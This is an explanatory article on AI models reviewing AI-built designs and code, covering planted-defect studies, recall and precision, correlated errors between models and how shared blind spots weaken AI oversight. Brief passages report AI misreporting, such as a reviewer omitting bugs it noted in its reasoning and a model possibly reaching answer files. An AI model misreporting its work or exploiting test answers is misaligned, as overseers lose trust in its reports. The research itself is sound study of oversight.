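# Review of an AI-built system by a second AI model: what it finds and what it misses

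## What a second-model review is and how it is measured

A second-model review is a check in which one AI model criticises a system that another AI model has designed or written, before anyone relies on it. Both are large language models, which generate text and program code. The model that produced the work is the builder, and the one that criticises it is the reviewer. The reviewer normally works in a fresh session, a new conversation with no memory of how the work was produced, and it may come from a different developer. Both arrangements are meant to keep the reviewer from repeating the builder's mistakes. The work under review can be a plan, a design document, a program or a set of tests. GitHub's *About the rubber duck agent* describes a reviewer that takes all four.

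The practice spread in 2025 and 2026 because models began to write more code than people could read. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025, and human review becomes the bottleneck once people cannot keep up. Anthropic reported this figure about itself, and other firms report much lower ones. Fortune (2026) cites a study in *Science* that put the AI-written share of Python functions on GitHub in the United States at about 29%. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, report that OpenAI's automated reviewer handled more than 100,000 outside pull requests (proposed changes to a codebase) a day by October 2025, though it shares its underlying model with OpenAI's code generator. In April 2026 GitHub launched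 a reviewer from a different model family than the builder, at first for sessions in which Claude was the builder. A month later GitHub (2026) added the reverse pairing, with Claude criticising the work of GPT models.

### Findings, verdicts and rewrites

A reviewer can return three things. A finding is a claim that one particular flaw exists. A verdict is an overall decision to accept or reject the work. A rewrite is a changed version of the work.

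An invented example shows the difference. An AI agent has built a service that states the probability that a supplier's delivery will be late, and the service orders backup stock whenever that probability is above 0.3. Its design has four flaws:

- It records no outcomes, so nobody can find out whether deliveries given a 30% chance of being late are in fact late about 30% of the time (the property called calibration).
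- It treats suppliers as independent of one another, although one storm or port strike can delay many of them together.
- It has no path for a stale data feed, and would go on forecasting from last week's shipping data.
- It gives two different timeouts for the same request to the feed, 30 seconds in one place and five minutes in another.

A reviewing model can produce a finding ("The two timeouts contradict each other"), a verdict ("Reject"), or a rewrite, such as a new draft that sets both timeouts to 30 seconds. The rewrite removes the contradiction even if nobody wanted that value.

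Reviews often combine findings with fixes. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) defines a review as a set of comments, each paired with a code change that resolves the problem. Others deliberately separate the two. *Models should verify each other*, a set of course slides from UT Austin, gives the reviewer read-only access and requires a class, a severity and a location for every finding, while the builder decides what to edit. *Second Opinion*, a review add-on from the security firm Trail of Bits, also produces findings and applies no fixes.

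These outputs also need to be measured separately, because success at one does not establish success at another. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) asked 12 models to label hardware-description code correct or buggy, or to abstain. In an audit of the explanations behind 1,309 right "buggy" verdicts, 94% named the real defect. The weakest model, Llama 3.3 70B, labelled 74% of the faulty modules buggy but correctly explained only 41% of them. A rewrite that passes the tests does not show that the model understood the original fault either, since a model can often regenerate the code from the specification.

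### Neighbouring practices

A test runs the program and yields an observation, whereas a review yields an opinion. *Refute-or-Promote*, a 2026 paper on finding security flaws, reports an extreme case in which more than 80 reviewing agents, some of them told to argue against the claim, unanimously endorsed a vulnerability in the encryption library OpenSSL that did not exist. A single empirical test showed they were wrong. Tests also miss faults, and in *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026), model-generated test suites caught at most about 30% of them, even after correction with explicit descriptions of the intended behaviour. The delivery service could pass every test its builder wrote and still keep no record of outcomes. A design on paper cannot be run at all, and Jin and Chen (2026) point out in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* that many code reviews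 are in much the same position, with only a written requirement and the code to go on.

Self-correction means asking the builder whether its work is right in the same conversation, where it still has its own diagnosis in its context. Song's *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) cites earlier work by Huang and colleagues in which self-correction without outside feedback lowered accuracy. Scoring is a separate task in which a model acts as a judge and grades an answer or ranks several. A grade of seven out of ten for the delivery design would give the builder no specific fault to repair.

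### Recall, precision and F1

Suppose the delivery design has exactly the four flaws above, and a reviewer returns six findings. Three are real flaws: the independence assumption, the stale feed and the timeouts. The other three are false alarms. The reviewer misses the fourth flaw, the lack of a record of outcomes.

Recall is the share of the real flaws that the review reports, here 3 of 4, or 75%. Precision is the share of the reported flaws that are real, here 3 of 6, or 50%. F1 combines the two as their harmonic mean:

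F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.50 × 0.75 / 1.25 = 0.60

F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, stays near the lower of the two, so a reviewer cannot score well by listing every conceivable complaint. A reviewer with 100% recall and 5% precision has an F1 below 0.10.

Measured results can be a good deal worse than the invented ones. In Song's earlier experiment, *Cross-Context Review* (2026), each text under review contained five deliberate errors. A fresh session of the builder's own model returned 4.5 findings per text on average, of which 1.4 matched one of the five and 3.1 did not, and it missed the remaining 3.6. Precision was 31.5%, recall 27.1% and F1 28.6%. (Putting the two averages into the formula gives 29.1%. Song computed F1 for every session and then averaged, a common practice that makes published figures fail to add up by small amounts.)

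F1 gives recall and precision equal weight, which may not suit the people who have to read the findings. Trębacz and colleagues propose valuing a finding by what it costs and saves:

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

A finding about the stale feed might have an even chance of being right. If a correct finding saves ten hours, checking it takes half an hour, and a false alarm wastes a further hour, reporting it saves 5 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 4 hours on average. On the same assumptions, a remark about wording that would save half an hour if correct loses 0.75 hours on average, so the reviewer should not have reported it. OpenAI's team accepted somewhat lower recall for this reason, since developers stop using a noisy reviewer.

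Verdicts need separate measures because a verdict is one answer about a whole system. The usual measures are the false acceptance rate, the share of faulty systems the reviewer accepts, and the false rejection rate, the share of sound systems it rejects.

### How planted-defect studies work

Measuring recall requires knowing how many flaws a system contains, and nobody knows this for a real system. Researchers therefore use planted defects, which they create by altering or deleting passages in an existing design or program. They list every change and give the reviewer the altered text without the list. A person, a program or another model then compares the reviewer's findings with the list, and recall is the share of the planted defects that the reviewer found.

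OpenAI used the method early, for a reviewer called CriticGPT. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) paid contractors to edit subtle bugs into model-written code and describe each bug as if they had caught it in review. The contractors also had to check that an existing AI critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts, although the team did not strictly enforce this. Having a known bug to look for made critiques easier to judge, because people judging a free-form critique often cannot verify an obscure claim or notice what the critique left out. *Tricky²* (2026), a collection of programs with both human and model errors, gives another reason for inserting bugs. Naturally occurring model faults would be more realistic, but records of which code a model wrote are scarce and most codebases are closed.

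Matching a reviewer's findings to the list of planted errors can itself introduce error. Song used an automatic matcher over 150 planted errors in 30 texts. A finding scored three points for citing the right line, up to four for shared keywords and one for the right error type, and two points were enough for a match. A finding on the right line could therefore count as a hit while describing a different problem. Farrag (2026), in *The Elephant-Goldfish Model for software design review*, tested Google's design-review tool on 47 public design documents with nine planted defects each. He used three model judges to match the findings, then tested the judges. They recognised 3,362 of 3,384 findings that he had planted for them to match, and wrongly credited 26 of 2,256 sham defects. He corrected an observed recall p to (p − f)/(s − f), where s is the judges' sensitivity and f is the rate at which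 they credited sham defects. At those overall rates an observed 50% becomes 49.7%, so matching error can explain very little of his results, provided the judges did as well on real findings as on the controls.

### Two standing weaknesses

Planted flaws may be easier or harder to catch than natural ones. Mahmud compared the two kinds on the same 42 hardware designs. One faulty version of each design contained a real mistake by a code-generating model, and the other contained a mechanical change to a single operator. The 12 reviewers together missed 28 of 504 real faults but only 9 of 504 mechanical ones, so a test with only planted faults would have put the miss rate at about a third of its true value. McAleese and colleagues found the opposite. Their inserted bugs were more severe than natural ones and harder for people to catch. But their contractors were trying to insert bugs that a critic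 would miss, and somebody had already caught the natural bugs.

Some planted flaws are barely disguised. *Diff-Based Code Corruption using LLMs for Large-Scale Bugfix Benchmarking* (2026) quotes an earlier test set in which the faulty line contains the words "bug introduction". *BuggyMLE* (2026) grades the realism of bugs in machine-learning code from 1 to 5. The lowest grade covers open sabotage excused by invented comments, and the top grades cover mistakes an honest engineer could make. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), Litvak planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had to start again because models found the first set too easily. He also spread the errors evenly across categories, although nobody knows how often each kind occurs in real papers.

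The number of flaws per document also affects the score. In *Beyond Single Bugs* (2025), Qwen2.5-72B found 91% of vulnerabilities in C files that contained one each, and 39% in files that contained nine. Recall on a document with nine planted defects is therefore a poor predictor of recall on a design with one or two. Farrag ran a small check on 11 documents, each with a natural defect that a later correction had revealed. A single reviewer with only the document found 4 of the 11, compared with 88% of the planted defects that were visible in the text. Eleven cases with one review each are too few to give a precise rate, but the gap is wide enough to justify caution about the 88%.

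The other weakness concerns precision. The original text had flaws before anyone altered it, and a reviewer who finds one of them gets no credit. Song explicitly counts such a finding as a false alarm. In Farrag's experiment, the single document-only reviewer returned 23 findings per report, and about 18.5 of them matched nothing on the list. Some of those are surely noise and some are surely real, but the experiment provides no way to separate them. For this reason, Litvak makes no claim about precision. His best system caught 71 errors with 512 comments, and his worst caught 30 with 125. Without knowing how many of the extra comments were sound, it is hard to tell how much of the best system's lead came from writing more.

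In the delivery example, if one of the three findings counted as false alarms was actually a fifth flaw, precision would rise from 50% to 67% and recall from 75% to 80%. Any further flaws that both the researchers and the reviewer missed would lower recall. The precision figures in planted-defect studies are therefore best read as minimum values, although loose matching can make even these too high.

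In *CR-Bench-v2*, Pereira and colleagues used real bugs instead of planted ones. They traced known bugs in open-source Python projects back to the pull requests that introduced them, then had reviewing systems examine those 174 changes. Correct comments about anything other than the known bug were classed as valid suggestions and did not count against the reviewer. The best systems found about a third of the known bugs. In a retrospective analysis of its own code, Anthropic found that automated review would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. Scoring in *CR-Bench-v2* was still not objective, because models judged which class each comment belonged to. The researchers checked one of these judges on a sample of 60 comments, and it agreed with the majority of three human developers 72% of the time.

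## What makes a reviewer independent

A reviewer can be independent of the builder in three separate ways. It can work in a fresh session, it can be a different model with different training and weights, and it can work with less information, for example without the original request or without an earlier reviewer's conclusions. Studies often change two of these at once.

Suppose the builder of the delivery service wrote, halfway through a long conversation, that treating suppliers as independent was a harmless simplification. A reviewer in the same conversation would see that justification. A fresh session of the same model would not, but if the model tends to assume independence when it writes forecasting systems, the new session would share that tendency, while a different model might not. A reviewer that does not see the request has to judge the design on its merits, but it cannot tell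 whether the design does what was requested.

Some reviewing models differ more from the building model than others. *When Does Verification Pay Off* (2025) distinguishes between a model checking its own solutions, those of a larger or smaller model in the same family, and those of a model from another family. It counts a base model and its post-trained version as separate families because the two often behave so differently. If a company builds with one Claude model and reviews with another, the reviewer is a different model, but it differs less from the builder than GPT would.

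### The argument for a second model

The case for a second model has three premises:

1. Builders make errors that they do not notice.
2. Reviewing models find some of these errors.
3. The errors that a second model misses are not the ones that the builder missed.

Planted-defect studies leave little doubt that reviewers find some errors and overlook many. The reason to use a different model as the reviewer is the premise that the two models miss different errors. This could mean only that their misses do not overlap completely, or it could make the stronger claim that their misses are statistically independent, so that knowing one model overlooked a flaw does not help predict whether the other will.

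The two readings predict different results. If m₁ and m₂ are the shares of flaws that two reviewers miss, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, the share that both miss is

m₁m₂ + ρ √(m₁(1 − m₁) m₂(1 − m₂))

If two reviewers each find 40% of the flaws, the share they find together depends on how correlated their misses are. With independent misses (ρ = 0), both reviewers miss the same 36% of the flaws, so together they find 64%. With a correlation of 0.3, they find about 57%. With a correlation of 1, they miss exactly the same flaws, so the second review adds nothing and the total stays at 40%.

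The weak reading of independence, that two reviewers find more together than either finds alone, is almost always true and proves little. As Song notes, it holds for any two imperfect reviewers that are not identical. That includes two sessions of the same model. A different model is worth using only if it adds more than another review by the first model would.

### Independently written programs

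Software engineers tested the strong reading of independence on human programmers forty years ago. In N-version programming, several people write the same program separately, all the versions run in parallel, and a voter takes the majority output as correct. If three versions each fail on one input in a thousand, two or more will fail together on only about three inputs in a million, provided that their failures are independent.

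Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* reported a direct test in 1986 of whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven programmers at two universities wrote a program from the same specification without communicating, and each version ran on a million test inputs. Many of the versions failed on the same inputs. Ganssle, who edits *The Embedded Muse*, quotes the conclusion that a model based on independence "has to be rejected at the 99% confidence level". Knight and Leveson limited the claim to the problem they had used. Proponents of multi-version programming attacked the experiment anyway. Knight and Leveson responded with *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, which accused them of describing the experiment inaccurately.

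*Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990) describes the individual versions as extremely reliable, but reports that they failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. It concludes that minor differences in the development environment would do little to reduce these joint failures. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) gives a plausible reason. All the versions come from one specification, every specification is ambiguous somewhere, and people with similar training resolve the ambiguity in the same wrong way. For example, if the request for the delivery service never defines "late", the builder may measure lateness from the date the supplier promised when the customer meant the date on the order. A reviewer with similar training could easily make the same assumption and see no problem.

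Language models show the same pattern. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and Vieira, 2026) had twelve models solve 224 programming problems and combined the programs by majority vote. Groups of three and five programs achieved 43% and 44% of the reliability gain expected if the programs failed independently. The figure fell below 30% when one model wrote all the programs in a group, so mixing models helped but did not make their failures independent.

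### How often models make the same mistakes

How often two models agree is a poor measure of whether they err together, because accurate models agree mostly when both are right. Two models that are each right 90% of the time, with unrelated errors, will be both right or both wrong on 82% of questions. Researchers therefore either look only at the errors or subtract the agreement that accuracy alone would produce.

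*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, against 33% for random choice. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, the figure was 42%, against 13% for random choice. Some of this excess may come from the questions, since some wrong options are more tempting than others. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often on wrong answers. More accurate models did too, even after accounting for company and architecture.

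*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) used the other approach, with a measure that removes chance agreement, and came to the same conclusion. The study sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with models from other developers in the same group. The models' mistakes became more alike as accuracy rose, and harder questions explained little of the trend. Both studies used multiple-choice questions and models that are now old. Finding a flaw in a design is a different task because the reviewer has no list of possible flaws to choose from.

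### Effective votes

If a team asks several models to accept or reject a design, their agreement is weaker evidence when their errors are correlated. The usual measure of this loss is the number of independent judges that would provide the same information.

Let each of n judges have an error of 1 when it is wrong and 0 when it is right, and let σ² be the variance of that error. If the errors are independent, the variance of the panel's average error is σ²/n. If every pair of judges has correlation ρ, the variance rises to σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n. A panel of n_eff independent judges would have variance σ²/n_eff. Setting the last two expressions equal gives

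n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Ten judges with an average correlation ρ of 0.21 give 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21) = 10 / 2.89, or about 3.5 effective votes. As more judges with the same average correlation are added, the number approaches 1/ρ, about 4.8 here, so even a hundred judges would give fewer than five effective votes.

The main panel in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) consisted of five small open-weight models with two prompts each, and the judges had to pick the better of two responses. Stronger models had more correlated errors. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies, were right about 92% of the time on 400 pairs. The correlation between their errors was 0.56, so the three judges together had 1.4 effective votes. Each judge made only about 30 errors, so the correlation is a rough estimate (95% interval 0.42 to 0.68). Using models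 from different companies did not seem to matter much. The errors of leading models from different providers had an average correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.40 among three Gemini models.

A leading model and a small open-weight one had a correlation of only 0.07, so adding five small judges to a panel of six leading ones raised its effective votes, a measure of how much separate information a panel provides, from 1.88 to 3.83. The accuracy of the panel's majority rose slightly, from 90.0% to 91.5%, but the three-company panel, with 1.4 effective votes, scored 93.3%. Hossain and colleagues warn against using effective votes to predict accuracy. A judge can be highly independent because it often makes mistakes that the other judges don't.

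Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found even fewer effective votes on a different task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another. On 1,000 items, nine models from seven families had a mean error correlation of 0.391, which made them worth 2.18 effective votes. Adding more similar judges would raise that to at most about 2.6. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, while fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member was right 71.8% of the time. On two other datasets, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. Kohli treated the majority label from 100 human annotators as the right answer and deliberately included items on which people disagree, so some of the shared "errors" may be defensible readings.

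The nine judges were unanimous on 319 items and wrong on 9.1% of them. Nine independent judges of the same quality would almost never all be wrong on the same item. The agents that all endorsed a nonexistent OpenSSL flaw were an extreme case of this kind of shared error.

Voting matters when reviewers give verdicts, but not when they list findings, because one reviewer that notices the missing outcome record is enough. For a list of findings, correlation between reviewers reduces how many problems they find together, as in the formula for shared misses. Measuring that reduction takes an experiment with actual reviews.

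### Song's experiment

Song's October 2026 study, *When Does a Second Model Help?*, is the most direct test of the third premise. It reuses the 30 artifacts and 150 planted errors from his earlier experiment. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the artifacts in Korean (ten code modules, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts) and planted the errors. Song compared ten review conditions, with three runs per artifact, for a total of 900 sessions. Four conditions used Claude Opus 4.6 as the reviewer. The other six used GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro or the lightweight Gemini 2.5 Flash, each with and without the original request.

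| Reviewer | Session | Saw the original request | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | fresh | yes | 38.4% | 32.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | fresh | no | 39.8% | 32.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | fresh | no | 29.3% | 29.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (builder) | fresh | no | 27.1% | 28.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (builder) | same as building | yes | 28.3% | 27.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | fresh | no | 23.9% | 27.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | fresh | yes | 24.9% | 26.8% |
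| Gemini 2.5 Flash | fresh | yes | 20.0% | 24.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (builder) | fresh | yes | 21.8% | 23.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (builder) | same as building, second pass | yes | 22.7% | 21.7% |

GPT-5.4, the best cross-model reviewer, scored 32.3%, and the builder's model in a fresh session without the request scored 28.6%. The difference is not statistically significant, but the two may still differ. Gemini 2.5 Flash with the request scored 24.0%, below a plain self-review in the original conversation. It trailed GPT-5.4 by more than twice as much as the builder's model did. A different model evidently doesn't help if it is a much weaker reviewer, although even the gap between GPT-5.4 and Flash would not remain significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

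The overall scores combine types of artifact on which different reviewers did best. On code, the builder's own model did best, with an F1 of 40.7% in a fresh session against 37.2% for GPT-5.4. On tutorials, GPT-5.4 scored 42.1% and the builder's model 24.5%, and all six cross-model conditions beat all four same-model ones. A design document is closer to a tutorial than to a code module, so the tutorial results are encouraging for cross-model design review. Song gives no margins of error for these categories, and each contains ten artifacts.

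#### What two reviews find together

Song compared pairs of reviews using the first run of each condition, with no reviewer seeing the request. The builder's model matched 56 of the 150 errors and GPT-5.4 matched 64. Both matched 35 of the same errors, so together they matched 85 (56.7%). Two reviews by the builder's model together matched 64 (42.7%). The gain of 14 percentage points from pairing different models is significant (95% interval 6.7 to 22.0).

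This supports the weak reading of the third premise and counts against the strong one. The builder's model missed 62.7% of the errors and GPT-5.4 missed 57.3%. If the misses were independent, both models would have missed 0.627 × 0.573 = 36% of the errors, and together they would have found the other 64%, or 96 errors, but they found only 85. The formula for shared misses gives a correlation of about 0.3. Two different models found more errors than two runs of one model, but they still missed many of the same ones.

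Another weakness of the comparison is that GPT-5.4 was also the stronger reviewer. Replacing a weaker reviewer with a stronger one raises coverage whether or not the two have different blind spots. A fairer test compares the mixed pair with two reviews by GPT-5.4. On the 29 artifacts where every session succeeded, the mixed pair matched 82 of 145 errors and the two GPT-5.4 reviews matched 76. The gain of 4.1 percentage points is not significant (95% interval −2.1 to 10.3). Adding Gemini 2.5 Pro as a third model raised coverage from 56.7% to only 58.0%.

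Song also measured overlap as the number of errors that both reviews found, divided by the number that at least one found. The average overlap was 52.2% between two fresh sessions of the builder's model, 46.1% between the builder's model and GPT-5.4, and 36.5% between the builder's model and Flash. Flash overlapped least with the builder's model and was also the weakest reviewer, much like the small judges in Hossain's panels, so its low overlap is partly a result of finding fewer errors.

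A small side study suggests that different models' findings may overlap least on questions of design. Three models audited two C libraries for security from the viewpoints of an attacker, a defender and an architect. Their findings overlapped least from the architect's viewpoint, at 7.5%. Nobody checked whether those findings were real flaws, so this is only weak evidence.

#### Limits of the experiment

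Song's paper has a single author, and the earlier preprints that supplied the artifacts and the same-model reviews have not been peer reviewed. The mixed pair's 56.7% is also the highest of several possible figures, because the builder's model matched 56 errors in its first run but only 37 and 29 in the other two. Across all combinations of runs, mixed pairs matched 44.7% to 56.7%, and pairs from the builder's model matched 30.0% to 42.7%. Every mixed pair therefore matched more than any pair from the builder's model, but these combinations reuse the same few runs and are not separate experiments.

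Nobody checked the automatic matching by hand. Its keywords came from Korean descriptions of the errors, but in the first run 20 of the builder's 30 reviews were in English. The matching may therefore have missed some errors that the builder's model found and inflated the mixed pair's advantage.

The records have problems too. Song found that 92% of the finding descriptions in one same-session run appeared word for word in the script that wrote the result files, and excluded the run. He also excluded 14 failed calls to the other models, which left 856 sessions. The remaining same-model records contain no raw model output. GPT-5.4 ran in a tool that could read files in its working directory. No record shows which directory that was, so GPT-5.4 may have had access to the answer files, although none of its findings mention them.

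Song tested only one reviewer model at each level of ability, so the design cannot separate a reviewer's ability from its identity. Only one model built the artifacts. If GPT-5.4 had built half of them and Claude had reviewed those, Song could have seen whether each model was worse at reviewing its own work. He also ran the pair comparison on an outside dataset of errors in model responses from early 2024. The mixed pair was 0.5 points ahead, with an interval from −1.2 to 2.2, which neither confirms nor contradicts the main result.

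### What the session and the request contribute

A fresh session takes little effort, and people often recommend it as the basic safeguard, but the evidence for it is weaker than it first appeared. *Cross-Context Review*, the preprint that supplied Song's same-model data, originally reported that a fresh session clearly beat a review in the building conversation. That advantage came from the first of three runs. The corrected version averages over all usable runs and gives an F1 of 28.6% for the fresh session against 27.1% for a single review in the building conversation (p = 0.26). The fresh session still beat a repeated review in the building conversation, which scored 21.7% (p = 0.004), largely because the second pass added findings that matched no planted error.

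Changing the session also made little difference to which errors the model found. Reviews by the builder's model in the old and new sessions overlapped by 59.9%, no lower than the overlap between two fresh sessions. Changing the model did lower the overlap. These results fit the idea that a model's blind spots come mostly from its training and only partly from the conversation. But the fresh reviewer also didn't have the original request, so the session comparison changes two things at once.

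The request itself had no consistent effect. Without it, GPT-5.4's F1 fell from 32.3% to 32.1%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 26.8% to 29.0% and Flash's from 24.0% to 27.0%. If failed sessions count as zero, Flash's gain shrinks to 0.9 points. For the builder's model in a fresh session, the score was 23.8% with the request and 28.6% without it (p = 0.057 in *Cross-Context Review*).

Song suggests that a reviewer given the requirements may check the work only against them. That is a guess, and GPT-5.4's results are mixed: when it did not see the request, its F1 fell from 37.2% to 29.8% on code but rose from 15.4% to 25.8% on presentation scripts. A reviewer can recognise some flaws only if it knows what was agreed, and these experiments did not plant flaws of that kind.

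Withholding an earlier reviewer's conclusions can help keep a later review independent. In a pilot that Song describes from another of his preprints, later reviewers who could see earlier conclusions merely confirmed them. Two reviewers that read each other's findings before writing their own can end up repeating the same opinion.

### Preference for one's own output

Models tend to rate their own output above comparable text from other sources, as Panickssery and colleagues reported in 2024. This tendency has two possible causes, which need different remedies.

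A model may be less critical of text because its context marks the text as its own. *Cross-Context Review* cites work by Tsui on 14 open-source models, which often failed to correct errors in their own output but corrected the same errors when they were presented as someone else's text. The average failure rate was 64.5%. A fresh session should help because the model then sees the work as outside material. *Cross-Context Review* did not measure this effect directly, and the small gain from its fresh sessions suggests that the effect is only part of the problem.

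The other cause is that both models make the same mistakes. Kim and colleagues used models to grade the answers of other models and found that each grader overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, especially those from its own company. A grader that would have given the same wrong answer marks that answer as right, even if it doesn't recognise or favour the other model's work. Starting a fresh session doesn't help, because the error comes from the model's weights. For example, if both models wrongly treat supplier delays as independent events, the reviewer won't report the assumption as an error.

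Goel and colleagues showed that the effect extends to any model that makes similar mistakes. Nine judges graded other models' free-text answers without seeing the correct ones. The more a model's mistakes resembled the judge's, the higher it scored, with an average correlation of 0.84. Part of that comes from accuracy, since better models resemble good judges, but with accuracy held constant the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge, and significant for all nine. One Qwen judge rated a small Qwen model 71% correct and a larger Llama model 67% correct, although the Llama model was ten points more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions. A reviewer's independence therefore depends on whether it makes different mistakes from the model whose work it reviews, which choosing a reviewer from another developer doesn't guarantee.

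Separating this effect from ability requires an experiment in which several models check their own work and one another's. *PROVE* (2026), a study of medical questions about images, comes close. It scores a checker by the chance that it rates a wrong answer as more suspect than a right one, so guessing scores 0.5. Checking by another model scored 0.821 and self-checking scored 0.726. Much of that gap reflects ability, because the other model was always GPT-5.4, which scored 0.801 on its own answers, while the remaining models scored about 0.645 on theirs. But every model, including GPT-5.4, did worst on its own answers, a pattern that a difference in ability cannot easily produce.

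### Counts from working codebases

The largest field comparison comes from Greptile, a company that sells AI code review. Caridad (2026), in *Models are worse at reviewing their own code*, collected 500 pull requests written by Claude Code and 500 written by OpenAI's Codex. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each reviewed all of them three times. The models found 60.0% and 62.0% of the serious bugs in each other's code, and 53.7% and 50.5% in their own.

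Unlike Song's, this design can test whether one model is simply the better reviewer. Such a model would have done better on both sets of code, but GPT did better on Claude's code and Claude did better on GPT's. Caridad also reports that the bugs a model introduces most often tend to be the ones it misses in review, and in his figures this holds for six of eight categories. Missing behaviour made up 35% of the bugs in Claude's code and 24% of those in Codex's, and GPT found more of these bugs than Claude did (69% against 63%).

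Greptile has a commercial interest in the result, since it now offers a feature that sends each pull request to a model other than its author. The study gives no margins of error, and a model matched the review comments to the list of known bugs. Caridad also had to adjust GPT's instructions because it initially posted only one or two comments per review and left out bugs it had mentioned in its reasoning. A gap of roughly nine points could depend on choices like these. The reversal between the two sets is harder to attribute to them, but it needs confirmation from someone without a commercial interest in the result.

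Stone (2026), in *A Single LLM Is an Incomplete Code Reviewer*, has no product to sell but less control over the data. For two months, one software team sent each of its code reviews to two to four models, and a person reconciled the findings. The team confirmed 154 defects in 18 reviewed pieces of work, and 87 of those defects (56.5%) were found by only one model. The median overlap between models from different companies was about 37%. On average, one provider covered 33.6% of the defects and two providers covered 57.1%.

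That last comparison exaggerates the benefit because its percentages refer to all 154 defects, including those in work that a given provider never reviewed. Google's model found 15.4% of the defects in the work it received, but its coverage in Stone's figures is 3.9%, a share of all 154. Part of the second provider's added coverage therefore comes from work that the first never saw. The team also never ran the same model twice on the same code, so nobody knows how much two reviews by one model would have overlapped. In Song's data, two reviews by the same model overlapped by only 52%.

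The models themselves found almost all of the defects on the confirmed list, and one of the reviewers, a Claude model, helped draft that list. Stone acknowledges this and declines to rank the models. He also reports cases that count against always using a different model for review. In several reviews, a fresh session of Claude examined code that Claude had written. It missed defects that other companies' models caught, but it alone caught some of the most consequential defects.

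Shopware's *An experiment in working with multiple AI models* describes a smaller case, in which the developer Martin Bens built a backup feature with Claude Code and used Codex to review it. When his Codex quota ran out, Claude models took over the reviewing, and one of them found that a failed import could wipe the user's stored data. Codex later reviewed the same code again and produced 16 more findings, 14 of which led to fixes. One of them overturned a decision that an earlier review had approved. But the Claude reviewers had access to the project's notes, and Codex may have remembered earlier sessions, so the model was not the only difference between the reviews.

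In a more controlled test, Bens then restored seven known defects to the code and had three GPT-5.6 models review it. Two of them found three defects each, though not the same three, and the third found one. All three models come from one company, so reviewers don't have to come from different vendors to find different defects. However, each model did this broad review only once, so some of the difference may be due to chance.

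## Design gaps: contradictions, broken agreements and missing parts

A reviewer can find a flaw only if it has the evidence that exposes it. Gaps in a design fall into three kinds, according to where that evidence is:

- A visible error shows in the document itself. Two passages contradict each other, or a statement is wrong.
- A broken agreement is a conflict with a decision recorded elsewhere, for example in the conversation where the customer explained what the system should do. The document can be clear and consistent and still specify the wrong system.
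- An omission is the absence of something the design needs. No sentence in the document is wrong, so the reviewer has to know from somewhere that a part is missing.

Farrag planted a contradiction, a broken agreement and a missing part in a design for handling chat commands. The text gives the number of emitted events as ten but lists twelve, which any careful reader can notice. Pending commands expire after five minutes, although the developer had asked for 60 seconds, and nobody can tell from the document that the developer wanted a different limit. The design also requires event logging but no longer includes the decision to switch off disk writes during tests. A reader who missed the discussion might still ask how the tests avoid writing to disk.

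In the delivery-forecast design, the two timeouts are a visible error. So is the assumption that suppliers are independent, though a reviewer needs to know that storms and port strikes can delay several suppliers at once to recognise it as wrong. The design also omits a record of outcomes and a path for handling a stale feed. None of these four flaws is a broken agreement, but there would be one if the purchasing manager and the builder had agreed that the service would order backup stock above a probability of 0.5. The design uses 0.3, and a reviewer who saw only the design would have no reason to question that number.

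Fixing a flaw can require more evidence than finding it. If a design contains two conflicting timeouts and people had agreed on five minutes, a rewrite that sets both to 30 seconds replaces the contradiction with a broken agreement, which is harder to notice.

A reviewer can find some omissions by checking the design against the recorded conversation. For example, the builder and the manager may have agreed to store each delivery's outcome, and the builder may then have left it out of the design. If nobody ever raised the subject, the reviewer has to know what a forecasting service normally contains to notice the omission.

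### The Elephant-Goldfish Model

The most detailed measurements of these gaps come from a test of a review method called the Elephant-Goldfish Model. Google Research's *Elephants, Goldfish and the New Golden Age of Software Engineering* (2026) summarises the essay that introduced the method. The elephant is a long chat session in which a person and a model discuss the project and write a detailed design document before any code exists. The goldfish is a fresh session that reads only the finished document. If the goldfish cannot understand the plan, the document needs more detail.

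Google's plugin for the method has five review stages: a high-level review, a comprehension test in which a fresh agent paraphrases the proposal, a technical critique, another high-level review, and a check that the design is ready to implement. The plugin then merges the findings into one report for the developer.

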